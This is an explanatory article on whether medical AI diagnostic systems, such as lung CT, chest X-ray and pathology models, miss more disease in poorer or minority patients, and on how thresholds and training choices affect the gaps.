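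Height was the only factor that made a clear difference to Sybil's gap between the sexes. Most of the men (76%) were taller than 68 inches (173 cm), compared with 6% of the women. Among people of similar height, Sybil's AUROC was still about 0.04 higher for women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Gaur and colleagues did not accept height as a justification for the gap, because it has no strong link with lung cancer risk.

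A British study shows how unstable results from small groups can be. In *Exploring Fairness in State-of-the-Art Pulmonary Nodule Detection Algorithms*, McCabe, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 5,290 scans from a lung screening study to test two programs that find nodules, the step before estimating whether a nodule is cancer. The first program's sensitivity, averaged over seven thresholds, was 0.52 for White participants and 0.36 for both Black and Asian participants. The second program's was 0.60 for White, 0.52 for Black and 0.47 for Asian participants. When the researchers trained the programs on men only, Asian participants had the highest sensitivity with both. The confidence intervals overlapped throughout, and the researchers found no clear evidence that unbalanced training data had reduced detection in any group.

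### Tissue slides and written case details

Developers are also building software to analyze biopsy tissue, which pathologists examine for signs of disease. Vaidya and colleagues tested such software in a 2024 study led from Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. The group announced that standard models performed differently across demographic groups, and the study's senior author told Healthcare in Europe that the differences by race, insurance type and age were marked. The models were more accurate for White patients than for Black patients, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI*. The differences were smaller, but still present, with foundation models, which learn from large collections of unlabeled images before developers adapt them to particular tasks.

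In December 2025 a team at Harvard Medical School published tests of four standard pathology models for cancer. Accuracy differed between groups in nearly 30% of the diagnostic tasks, according to Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories. One of these tasks was identifying the type of lung cancer in a tissue sample. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that this was less accurate for African American patients, and that the team's training method, FAIR-Path, reduced disparities by up to 88.5%. Choosing the wrong type differs from missing a cancer because the patient is already under a doctor's care, but the patient may get the wrong treatment.

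All of these studies compare different patients, so differences in their illnesses may account for some of the gaps. When a system accepts written information, researchers can rule this out by keeping the case the same and changing only the race and sex in the description. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, three general-purpose models from 2025, this way. The researchers presented each of 286 published radiology cases with eight combinations of race and sex and collected 123,552 responses. With basic prompts, they found ten significant differences in accuracy between groups. Black patients accounted for four of the ten instances in which a racial group had significantly lower accuracy. When the researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, they found no significant differences.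 The method cannot be applied directly to the X-ray and CT systems above, because they never receive the patient's race in words.

A new system can also make the opposite error from the method it is meant to improve. *Developing an integrated algorithm to support autism diagnostic decisions* describes a program that combined several sources of information about each child. The original diagnostic measures had overdiagnosed children, while the program systematically underdiagnosed those from marginalised groups.

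### Different patients and unreliable labels

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), of Imperial College London, challenged the 2021 results on chest X-rays in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*. They argued that the data could not show whether the networks were fair.

Comparing groups is difficult because they differ in age and in how often they are ill. In the Stanford collection, 21% of the images of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 15% for White women of that age. Over 40, the figures were 9% and 7%. A network trained on such data will tend to give younger patients a higher score for "no finding", which is correct on average. But if everyone has the same threshold, the network will wrongly classify a larger share of sick patients as healthy among the young than among the old. Black patients in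 these collections are also younger on average, so age may explain part of a racial gap in missed disease.

The labels are a more serious problem. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and nobody re-examined all the patients to confirm who was sick. When other researchers compared a sample of the labels with radiologists' annotations, the "no finding" labels scored only 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If doctors miss more disease in one group, their reports will contain those misses, and so will the training and test data.

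Suppose that, in the invented screening programme, doctors had recorded only 60 of the 80 cancers in the poorer group. A system that found exactly those 60 would appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, although its true sensitivity would be 75%. A system that found all 80 would also appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, but evaluators would count 20 of its correct detections as false alarms, so it would score worse than the system that repeated the doctors' mistakes.

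Bernhardt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from this. Anyone who treats the measured gaps as real must assume that the test labels are mostly correct. The training labels came from the same source, so they must be mostly correct too, and the networks cannot have learned to underdiagnose from them. This argues against Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' suggestion that networks copy doctors' errors, but it does not rule out other causes of underdiagnosis. Even a network trained on perfect labels could miss more disease in one group because it had too few examples from that group or because the threshold suited the majority. Labels are also less of a problem in the lung CT study, where the trial recorded whether participants were diagnosed with cancer, although Gaur and colleagues assumed these records were correct without checking them.

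Glocker and colleagues at Imperial then tested how much the mix of patients affected the results. They trained a network like the one from 2021, repeatedly drew images from the test data so that the racial groups had similar ages and the same rate of disease, and measured the same network again on those images.

| Error or measure | Test data | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate ("no finding"), Boston | Original | 25% | 19% |
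| Underdiagnosis rate ("no finding"), Boston | Rebalanced | 21% | 20% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Stanford | Original | 71% | 77% |
| Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs, Stanford | Rebalanced | 72% | 78% |

Rebalancing removed most of the gap for "no finding" but none of the gap for fluid around the lungs. Each side of the dispute can cite one of these results, and both came from the same network architecture and the same kind of X-ray. When the researchers tested each hospital's network on the other hospital's patients, the gaps stayed much the same, which suggests that they come more from the patients in the test data than from the training data.

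### Worse ranking or an unsuitable threshold?

Two faults can produce the same sensitivity gap. A system may be worse at telling sick from healthy people in one group, or it may tell them apart equally well but give everyone in that group lower scores. The sketch shows three groups, each with five healthy people (h) and five sick people (S). Scores rise from left to right, and the system flags everyone to the right of the line, which marks a threshold of 50 out of 100.

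```
Baseline        h   h   h   h S|h S   S   S   S
Shifted     h   h   h   h S h S|  S   S   S
Worse ranking   h   h S h S h  |h S   S   S
```

| Group | Sick people found | False alarms | AUROC | Cost of finding four of the five sick people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.96 | None, the system already finds four |
| Shifted | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.96 | Threshold of 40, with 1 false alarm |
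| Worse ranking | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.80 | Threshold of 35, with 2 false alarms |

In the shifted group, every score is 10 points lower than in the baseline group. The ranking of the people and the AUROC are unchanged, but one more sick person falls below the threshold. Lowering this group's threshold to 40 would give it the same results as the baseline group. In the group with worse ranking, two sick people have scores among those of healthy people. A lower threshold can find one of them only by raising more false alarms than the baseline group has. To do better, developers would need a better model or better images.

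In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested which fault is more common. They built 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available encoders (networks that convert an image into a list of numbers) with 13 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a separate set of images. The researchers then compared racial groups separately at the Boston and Stanford hospitals.

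None of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. At the shared threshold, however, the false alarm rate differed significantly between groups in 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. For every 100 X-rays without the finding, the typical model in Boston gave 12 more false alarms in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. At Stanford the difference was 6.

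This result and the order of the groups both fit the shifted pattern. In Boston, the group with the fewest false alarms also had the lowest sensitivity in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. That group was most often Hispanic patients. Among patients under 40, the typical model found 50% of positive cases in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients, with false alarm rates of 13% and 28%, respectively. The pattern was weaker at Stanford, where it appeared in 48 models, compared with 39 expected by chance, and Black patients most often had the lowest sensitivity.

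No racial difference in *sensitivity* was significant at either hospital, so the evidence for unequal misses is weaker than the evidence for unequal false alarms. Most findings are uncommon, which leaves fewer images for measuring sensitivity. The AUROC tests also had limited power. In the typical Boston model, a difference had to reach about 0.08 to be significant, so the tests could have missed one as large as Sybil's between women and men (0.07). Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the groups' AUROCs to be equal.

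They also found a weakness in the way many fairness studies calculate uncertainty. Patients often have several X-rays, and a test that treats each image as a separate person makes the data seem more informative than they are. To show this, the researchers shuffled the racial labels among patients so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A test that counted images still found a "significant" difference in false alarm rates about half the time, while a test that counted patients did so 5% of the time, as it should. However, of 21 differences reanalysed from published chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant when the researchers adjusted for repeated images.

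The results for insurance help show whether poorer patients fare worse. Within hospitals, false alarm rates differed significantly by insurance in 116 of the 117 models, and AUROC differed significantly in 59. When the researchers compared only patients of similar age, those numbers fell to 18 and zero. But their comparison included Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65. Patients aged 60 or older accounted for 81% of the X-rays from Medicare patients, 28% of those from Medicaid patients and 32% of those from privately insured patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare out for this reason, so age probably explains less of the higher underdiagnosis they found among Medicaid patients.

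Some gaps do involve ranking. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in AUROC between age groups within hospitals in 64 of their 117 models. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, reduced the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups by erasing information about age, sex and race from an encoder's output, so at least part of the age gap seems to depend on that information. In *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, a model that predicts pancreatic cancer from medical records had an AUROC of 0.901 for White patients and 0.870 for Black patients, with confidence intervals that did not overlap.

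One chest X-ray foundation model may have the same problem. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) tested it on 127,118 Stanford X-rays. They measured sensitivity minus the false alarm rate, which usually changes little when scores merely shift. For fluid around the lungs, the result for Black patients was 10.7% to 11.6% below the average across groups, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*. The more conventional network that the Imperial group had tested on the same X-rays had almost the same result for Black and White patients.

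The lung CT results can be read in the same way. Sybil's gap between the sexes looks like worse ranking for men, because both sexes had 90% specificity at the threshold in the table above, but the model found fewer of the men's cancers. Venkadesh21's racial gap looks at least partly like a shift, because Black participants had more missed cancers but slightly fewer false alarms. Their AUROC was also 0.07 lower, though, and 28 cancer scans are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

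Lotfinia and colleagues also trained encoders on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group, and the differences in false alarm rates did not shrink. They advise developers and hospitals to examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test whether changing the threshold works.

A hospital acts on whether the system flags a patient, not on its AUROC, so a sick patient who scores just below the threshold is sent home whatever the reason for the score. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues similarly argue that if a system underdiagnoses a group because disease is rarer in it, the sick members of that group are still at a disadvantage. In the invented programme, if the system were as sensitive for poorer people as for better-off people, it would find 16 of the 24 cancers it misses among them. Those 16 people have an undetected cancer whether the system ranked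 them badly or ranked them well but applied a threshold that did not suit them.

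## Why can a system be accurate mainly for well-off patients?

A diagnostic system learns from people who have reached a hospital, had a scan and received a diagnosis. Poverty can interfere at each step, and again when developers test the product and when hospitals act on its results. Some of these effects cause the system to miss more disease in poorer patients. Others hide the misses, because a person with undiagnosed cancer counts as healthy in the records.

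### Who gets scanned

Most Americans who qualify for lung cancer screening do not get it. *Assessment of Uptake Appropriateness of Computed Tomography for Lung Cancer Screening* used survey answers from 96,097 people, of whom 5,750 met the official screening criteria. Of those who qualified, 12.8% had had a CT scan to check for lung cancer, compared with 2.3% of those who did not. But the group that did not qualify was so much larger that it made up three-quarters of the respondents who had been scanned. People who qualified were more likely than others to have a household income below $50,000 and no education beyond high school. An archive of screening scans may therefore contain a larger share of better-off people than the population most in need of screening does.

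Insurance makes a large difference to who gets screened. *Examination of the Association Between Access to Care and Lung Cancer Screening* covers 1,355 American patients who qualified for screening between 2015 and 2017. Only 13% of those who paid for their own care completed a CT scan, compared with 37% of those with private insurance. The rate was highest, at 49%, among patients on Medicaid, so a low income does not always keep people out of the data, and lack of insurance may be the bigger obstacle.

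The timing of a patient's first scan also affects which tumours the system learns from. A tumour found after months of coughing is likely to be larger than one found in routine screening. If most poorer patients in the data were first scanned after symptoms appeared, the system will have few examples of early tumours from this group, which are the tumours screening is meant to find.

### Whose scans become training data

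The American trial that supplied the training scans for Venkadesh21 and Sybil recruited 53,454 people and screened them at 33 centres between 2002 and 2007. Participants had to be 55 to 74 and to have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 30 years. Gaur and colleagues cite research suggesting that this smoking requirement would exclude most Black Americans who develop lung cancer, because they tend to have smoked less. The age limits may also have excluded less educated smokers more often than more educated ones. The trial did not record income, but of the 5,911 scans Gaur and colleagues used, 7% came from people who had not finished high school and 30% from people with at least a bachelor's degree.

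Training data for other diseases come from a small number of places. Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020), in *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, reviewed 74 studies that had trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. Among the 56 studies where they could identify the home state of at least some patients, California appeared in 22, Massachusetts in 15 and New York in 14, while 34 states did not appear. About 60% of the studies relied on those three states alone, according to Stanford's institute for artificial intelligence (HAI). A patient's state is only a rough proxy for wealth, since California has many poor patients. Kaushal and colleagues did not test whether the algorithms worked worse in other states, and their count shows only that developers had little chance to find out.

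A group's share of the data matters because training reduces the average error over all patients. With the mix of people in the invented programme, that average is:

average error = 0.8 × error for better-off people + 0.2 × error for poorer people

If better-off patients outnumber poorer ones four to one, a change to the model that lowers the error for better-off patients by one unit lowers the average error even if it raises the error for poorer patients by almost four. This conflict arises only if the disease looks different in the two groups. Otherwise, whatever the model learns from one group also helps the other.

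In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of having few images from one sex. They trained networks on sets of chest X-rays in which women supplied 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. They kept the total number of images the same, matched the number of cases of each disease between the sexes, and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits of the data. When one sex supplied only 25% of the images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than when both sexes supplied equal numbers. Networks trained on equal numbers did not perform significantly worse on either sex than networks trained on that sex alone.

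The researchers changed only the mix of patients, so the experiment is good evidence that underrepresenting a group can worsen performance for that group. It is weaker evidence about income, because rich and poor people don't differ in anatomy the way men and women differ in chest shape. Income would have to affect performance through other differences, such as smoking damage, later diagnosis or worse images.

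A group's share of the data is also a poor guide to how well a particular model will work for it. Sybil worked better for women, although they were the minority in its training data. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Black patients supplied 9% of the data, Hispanic patients 3% and Asian patients 2%, yet the AUROC was lowest for Black patients, at 0.86, compared with 0.97 for Hispanic patients and 0.91 for Asian patients. The Hispanic and Asian groups were so small that their AUROCs are uncertain, but the model performed significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients.

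### Whose disease gets recorded

Developers have to tell the system which patients were sick, and they often rely on diagnoses that doctors made during ordinary care. Let r be a person's true risk of cancer, and let u be the share of cancers in that person's group that nobody diagnoses. If cancers go undiagnosed at the same rate at every level of risk, a model that fits the records perfectly will learn:

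predicted risk = r × (1 − u)

Suppose doctors never diagnose a quarter of the cancers among poorer people. A poorer person with a true risk of 2.4% would get a score of 1.8% and fall below a threshold of 2%. A better-off person with the same true risk and complete records would score 2.4%, and the system would flag her. A calibration check against the same records would not reveal the error, because the scores would match the rate of recorded cancers.

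This can happen only if the model can distinguish the groups, perhaps from an insurance code in the medical record or from features of the scan. Otherwise, it spreads the error over everyone. In the invented programme, poorer people have a fifth of the cancers, so an error affecting a quarter of their cancers affects 5% of the total. If the model could not distinguish the groups, it would give anyone with a true risk of 2.4% a score of about 2.3%, whichever group they belonged to.

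Missing diagnoses can also make a system look better in tests than it is, as with the chest X-ray labels. The invented system misses the cancers of 24 poorer people. If 20 of them are never diagnosed, its sensitivity for poorer people will appear to be 93%, higher than the 90% for better-off people, instead of the true 70%.

Dementia is a useful test case because doctors often fail to notice it. In *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*, Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained four types of model to predict dementia in two sets of people from the same Minnesota county. The 3,041 people in the smaller set had all taken cognitive tests as part of a study, and a panel decided who had dementia. The 19,572 people in the larger set were counted as having dementia if a doctor had entered a diagnosis code for it.

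The researchers compared the balanced error rate (the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate) between people in the most deprived neighbourhoods and everyone else. The rate for people in deprived neighbourhoods was 7% to 35% higher in the smaller set, depending on the model, and 6% to 9% higher in the larger set. This pattern would be expected if ordinary records hid some of the missed cases among poorer people. However, the smaller set included only 129 people from the most deprived neighbourhoods, and the researchers kept only 30% of the data for testing, so chance could also explain the difference.

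### Cost in place of need

Accurate records can still measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra help to people with complex medical needs. Places were limited, so the health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more to treat.

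Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that, because access to care is unequal, White patients are more likely than equally sick patients from racial minorities to seek treatment, so their bills are higher. The algorithm treated lower bills as a sign of better health.

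Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients selected for extra help by more than half. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* reports that removing the bias would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy check would not have found the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the algorithm predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. The fault was the decision to predict costs. A lung cancer system would have a similar fault if its developers trained it to predict who will have surgery, because it would treat patients who cannot afford an operation as not needing one.

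The case is limited as evidence. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that Obermeyer and colleagues studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre and later developed a fairer and more accurate version. They also compared patients by race, not income, but the same mechanism would affect anyone who goes without care because of the cost.

### Poor images and incomplete records

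Poor equipment can lower sensitivity even if every training label is correct. A small nodule that is clear on a sharp scan may disappear on a blurred one. If clinics in poorer areas have older scanners, more of their patients' tumours will score below the threshold and be missed.

A scan that is clear to a radiologist can also differ from the training data because it comes from a different machine or one with different settings. This does not always disadvantage poorer hospitals. The scans from the American lung trial are about twenty years old, so scans from hospitals with the newest machines may differ most from the training data.

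Gaps in medical records can make a system less accurate, just as blurred scans can. Juhn and colleagues studied two models that predict asthma attacks in children, and measured each family's socioeconomic status with HOUSES, an index based on the value and size of the home. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* reports that the balanced error rate was 1.35 times as high for children in the lowest quarter of the index as for other children. It attributes this partly to missing information, since 41% of the poorest children lacked relevant records, compared with 24% of the others.

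Most of the difference came from missed attacks. One model predicted 38% of the attacks among the poorest children and 59% among the others, and the second predicted 50% and 76%. The test included only 15 children from the poorest quarter. Eight of them had an attack, and the first model predicted three of these and the second four. The researchers did not fill in the missing information to see whether the models improved, so the link between incomplete records and missed attacks is plausible but unproven.

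Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the larger of their two datasets. Over five years, people in the most deprived neighbourhoods had an average of 0.71 years with no recorded visit to a doctor, compared with 0.54 for everyone else. A model has less data about a patient who goes a year without a visit, and the patient may have stayed away because they could not afford to go.

### Where developers test the product

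Tests on many kinds of patients could reveal these faults before a system reaches the clinic, but most tests take place in richer countries. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of systems already approved or in clinical use. High-income countries supplied 62.2% of the patient groups, upper-middle-income countries 32.9%, lower-middle-income countries 4.9%, and low-income countries none. Within China and the United States, the two largest contributors, most patients came from affluent regions or cities.

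Even products meant for poorer places are often tested elsewhere. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Point of Care Ultrasound (POCUS)* reviews software that helps staff in low-resource settings use portable ultrasound machines. Of the studies it covers, 45% took place in the United States and another 21% in Canada.

Test reports often leave out the information needed to find a gap between patient groups. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical models, found that 84% did not report patients' ethnicity and 31% did not report their sex. Chen and colleagues had to exclude 339 of the 510 studies they first identified because details about the patients or the results were missing.

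Systems seem to perform worse outside the place where they were developed. Chen and colleagues compared systems with human practitioners on the same cases. In the country or city where the systems were developed, their average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 77.3% for the practitioners. Elsewhere, the systems averaged 74.1% and the practitioners 76.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages cover many diseases, and the studies done where the systems were developed may have involved easier tasks. The figures also measure overall accuracy, so they do not show whether the systems missed more disease elsewhere or raised more false alarms.

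### After a flag

A flag helps a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose the invented system flags the cancers of 56 poorer people, but a quarter of them never have the follow-up scan or biopsy, perhaps because they cannot take time off work. Doctors would then confirm 42 of those cancers, so the programme would diagnose 53% of the group's 80 cancers instead of 70%. Even if engineers raised the system's sensitivity for poorer people to 90%, the programme would diagnose only 54 of the 80, or 68%.

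Lost follow-up can also damage the next version of the system. If the 14 unconfirmed cancers enter the training data as false alarms, the new version will learn to give lower scores to similar patients. It may then flag fewer of them, so more of their cancers will go undiagnosed and unrecorded.

Gaur and colleagues cite research showing that lung cancer survival is lower in communities where fewer people have finished high school. Lost follow-up would contribute to this difference, but so would later diagnosis and worse treatment.

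### Do poorer patients always fare worse?

Lung cancer screening results by education do not fit the pattern of more missed cancers. The table shows the results when Gaur and colleagues set each model's threshold to catch 90% of all cancers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Education | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkadesh21 | No high school diploma | 0.88 (0.77–0.97) | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) |
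| Venkadesh21 | Diploma or higher | 0.90 (0.87–0.92) | 0.67 (0.66–0.69) |
| Sybil | No high school diploma | 0.90 (0.80–0.98) | 0.36 (0.31–0.41) |
| Sybil | Diploma or higher | 0.91 (0.88–0.93) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) |

Sensitivity hardly differed between the groups, but less educated people had more false alarms. Venkadesh21 flagged 45% of cancer-free scans from people without a diploma and 33% of those from people with one. Sybil flagged 64% and 49%, respectively. In the invented programme, by contrast, poorer people have fewer false alarms and more missed cancers.

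One possible reason is that the less educated participants had more risk factors for lung cancer. They were older and had smoked for longer, and 71% of them had nodules at least 6 mm wide, compared with 62% of the others. Gaur and colleagues checked such factors one at a time, found that none explained the gap for either model, and judged the gap unfair. Several small differences together could still explain it. Age and nodule size did account for the gap in PanCan2b, a simpler risk calculator the researchers also tested.

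The trial also removed some obstacles that poorer patients face elsewhere, by offering everyone in the CT group the same three yearly scans and recording who developed cancer. Equal sensitivity under those conditions is encouraging, but it does not show that sensitivity would be equal in ordinary care. Only 41 of the cancer scans came from people without a diploma, so a gap of ten percentage points in sensitivity could have gone undetected.

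Results for other diseases are mixed. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* describes a model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease that was more accurate for patients of high socioeconomic status. Similar models for asthma and allergic rhinitis showed no significant difference. In *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, models that predict childhood obesity did slightly better for patients on Medicaid and for African American patients than for patients overall. Obesity may be a favourable case because clinics are less likely to miss a diagnosis that requires only a child's height, weight and age.

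In the dementia study, error rates were usually higher for people of low socioeconomic status, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every comparison that combined men and women. The results also depended on the measure of poverty. Women with low scores on the housing index had error rates equal to or lower than those of women with higher scores. Only 12% of the people with low scores also lived in one of the nation's most deprived neighbourhoods, so the two measures mostly classed different people as poor.

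There is moderate evidence that systems often work less well for poorer patients, and weaker evidence that they specifically miss more disease in these patients. Earlier chest X-ray results, which showed more missed disease among Medicaid patients, support the second claim, but Gaur's results by education do not.

### How the average can improve while the gap widens

A new system can help both groups and still widen the gap between them. Suppose that before the hypothetical programme bought its software, its radiologists found 75% of cancers among better-off people and 65% among poorer people. The table compares these rates with those under two ways of introducing the software.

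| | Cancers found, better-off (of 320) | Cancers found, poorer (of 80) | Total sensitivity | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 240 (75%) | 52 (65%) | 73% | 10 points |
| Software for everyone | 288 (90%) | 56 (70%) | 86% | 20 points |
| Software for better-off people only | 288 (90%) | 52 (65%) | 85% | 25 points |

Using the software for everyone finds 52 more cancers, 48 of them in better-off people. The gap between the groups doubles, even though neither does worse than before. If only the hospitals that serve better-off people can afford the software, the gap grows further, and it would grow even if the software worked equally well for everyone.

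A rising average can also hide harm to poorer patients. If radiologists had previously found 60 of the 80 cancers among poorer people, the software would reduce that number to 56. Total sensitivity would still rise from 75% to 86%, and a report that gave only the total would make the change look like a success.

### The cost of withholding an imperfect system

The same table gives a reason to use the software. If the programme withheld it from poorer people because it works less well for them, the software would no longer miss more of their cancers than of other people's, but the programme would find cancer in four fewer poorer people. The loss would be far greater in a place with no radiologist, where the programme might find none of the 80 cancers without the software, instead of 56.

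Tuberculosis screening is the clearest practical example, because many of the places with the most tuberculosis have few people trained to read chest X-rays. Since 2021, the World Health Organization has accepted software as an alternative to human readers when screening people aged 15 or older.

Chen and colleagues found that in groups poorly represented in the data, the systems lost their advantage over human practitioners but did not perform significantly worse. For Black and multiracial patients, average accuracy was 79.7% for the systems and 79.2% for the practitioners. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that such systems could be useful where resources are scarce.

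This evidence is weakest for poorer countries, where the need is greatest. In lower-middle-income countries, the systems averaged 76.7% accuracy and the practitioners 82.2%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the review included only about eight patient groups from those countries, too few to rule out a serious disadvantage. It included none from low-income countries. A comparison with practitioners is also of little use for judging the systems in places that have no practitioners.

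Roller and colleagues argue that a biased model may still benefit patients if it comes with clear warnings, especially where doctors have no other decision support. They propose something like the leaflet in a packet of medicine, which would list the model's results for each group and describe its training data. They add that this openness must not be an excuse for leaving the model as it is.

Whether an imperfect system helps also depends on what a clinic can do with its results. In the invented programme, the software flags 252 poorer people, 56 with cancer and 196 without. Further scans and treatment could save some of the 56, but if the clinic cannot arrange them, all 252 people would have a reason to worry and no way to find out whether they are ill.

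## How can sensitivity be equalised, and who pays for it?

Developers can equalise sensitivity by changing the thresholds of a finished system, training the system differently, or collecting more data. All three methods require developers to know which groups at least some past patients belong to, and two also require the hospital to know the group of each new patient.

| Method | What developers change | Group needed for each new patient? |
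|---|---|---|
| Group-specific thresholds | The score that leads to a flag | Yes |
| Reweighting or resampling | How much each patient counts in training | No |
| Training on the worst-off group | Which group's errors the training reduces | No |
| Penalties for unequal error rates | The quantity that training minimises | No |
| Removing demographic information | What the network keeps from the image | No |
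| Adding demographic information | What the network receives besides the image | Yes |
| Collecting more data | The patients in the training set | No |

### Moving the thresholds

The most direct method gives each group its own threshold. Developers read the thresholds off ROC curves, which plot sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. (AUROC is the area under such a curve.) The procedure has four steps:

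1. Gather patients who were not in the training data and whose diagnoses and groups are known.
2. Calculate each group's sensitivity and false alarm rate at every threshold, which gives one ROC curve per group.
3. Choose a target sensitivity and find the threshold at which each group reaches it.
4. Test those thresholds on further patients, because a threshold that gives exactly 90% sensitivity in one sample will usually give a slightly different figure in the next.

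For the invented programme, two points on each curve are enough:

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate, better-off | False alarm rate, poorer |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% |

The operators can level up by lowering the threshold for poorer people until the system finds 90% of their cancers, as it already does for better-off people. Or they can level down by raising the threshold for better-off people until the system finds only 70% of theirs.

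| | Shared threshold | Levelling up | Levelling down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, better-off | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity, poorer | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity, better-off | 90% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Specificity, poorer | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Cancers found | 344 | 360 | 280 |
| False alarms | 1,764 | 2,156 | 588 |
| Overall accuracy | 90.9% | 89.0% | 96.5% |

Levelling up finds 16 more cancers and adds 392 false alarms, about 25 for each extra cancer. All the false alarms go to healthy poorer people, so the group that benefits is also harmed, though the people harmed are not the ones whose cancers are found. The number of people who need follow-up rises from 2,108 to 2,516, and unless the hospital adds appointments, everyone in the queue will wait longer, including patients outside this group.

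Levelling down misses 64 more cancers, all in better-off people, and finds no extra cancers in poorer people. It also spares 1,176 healthy better-off people a false alarm. Because healthy people far outnumber those with cancer in screening, overall accuracy rises by more than five points. A manager who looked only at accuracy and the sensitivity gap would choose levelling down, since both options close the gap and levelling down is far more accurate.

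### Why maximising accuracy leads to levelling down

Developers can level down without meaning to. Mittelstadt and colleagues trace this to the common practice of choosing the most accurate model that satisfies the equality requirement. The requirement doesn't set how high sensitivity must be, so the level depends on which model is most accurate. Under this rule, a system that flags nobody would be chosen over both options above, because its sensitivity is 0% in both groups and its accuracy is 98%.

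Their example is an imaginary lung cancer predictor with lower sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients. Developers first reclassify some Black patients from low risk to high risk, starting with those about whom the system is least certain. This catches more cancers but somewhat reduces accuracy. Once the developers decide that any further loss of accuracy would be too great, they can still narrow any remaining gap by reclassifying White patients from high risk to low risk, but this does not help Black patients.

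A small calculation shows why software that maximises accuracy takes that second step. Suppose the system starts by flagging everyone whose risk is above 50%, which is the most accurate policy. Consider two ways to narrow the gap:

- Flag a Black patient with a risk of 20%. The chance that the decision about her is correct falls from 80% to 20%.
- Stop flagging a White patient with a risk of 55%. The chance that the decision about him is correct falls from 55% to 45%.

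The second change reduces accuracy by only a sixth as much as the first. If the groups have equal numbers of cancers, it also narrows the gap more, because the White patient is more likely to have cancer. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and others that, with calibrated scores, the most accurate way to achieve equality is to help the disadvantaged group and harm the advantaged one.

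They saw the same pattern when they ran Fairlearn, a popular set of fairness tools, on census income data. Set to equalise sensitivity between men and women, the software raised it for women and lowered it for men. Developers could easily overlook the loss, because fairness reports tend to give only the gap in sensitivity between groups.

### Minimum rates for every group

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing equality with a minimum rate, m, that every group must reach. For sensitivity, the rule becomes:

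choose the most accurate system for which sensitivity ≥ m in every group

Lowering sensitivity for the better-served group does not help satisfy this rule. The researchers tested the idea on the census data by setting a minimum for the share of each sex that the system classified as high earners. As they raised the minimum, the share for women rose until it equalled the share for men, and then both rose together. Reaching full equality this way reduced accuracy more than the standard method did. However, a lower minimum gave women the same share as the standard method, left the share for men unchanged, and lost less accuracy. Because the researchers used income records and measured the results on the training data, the results show how the approach works but not how much accuracy it would lose in a hospital.

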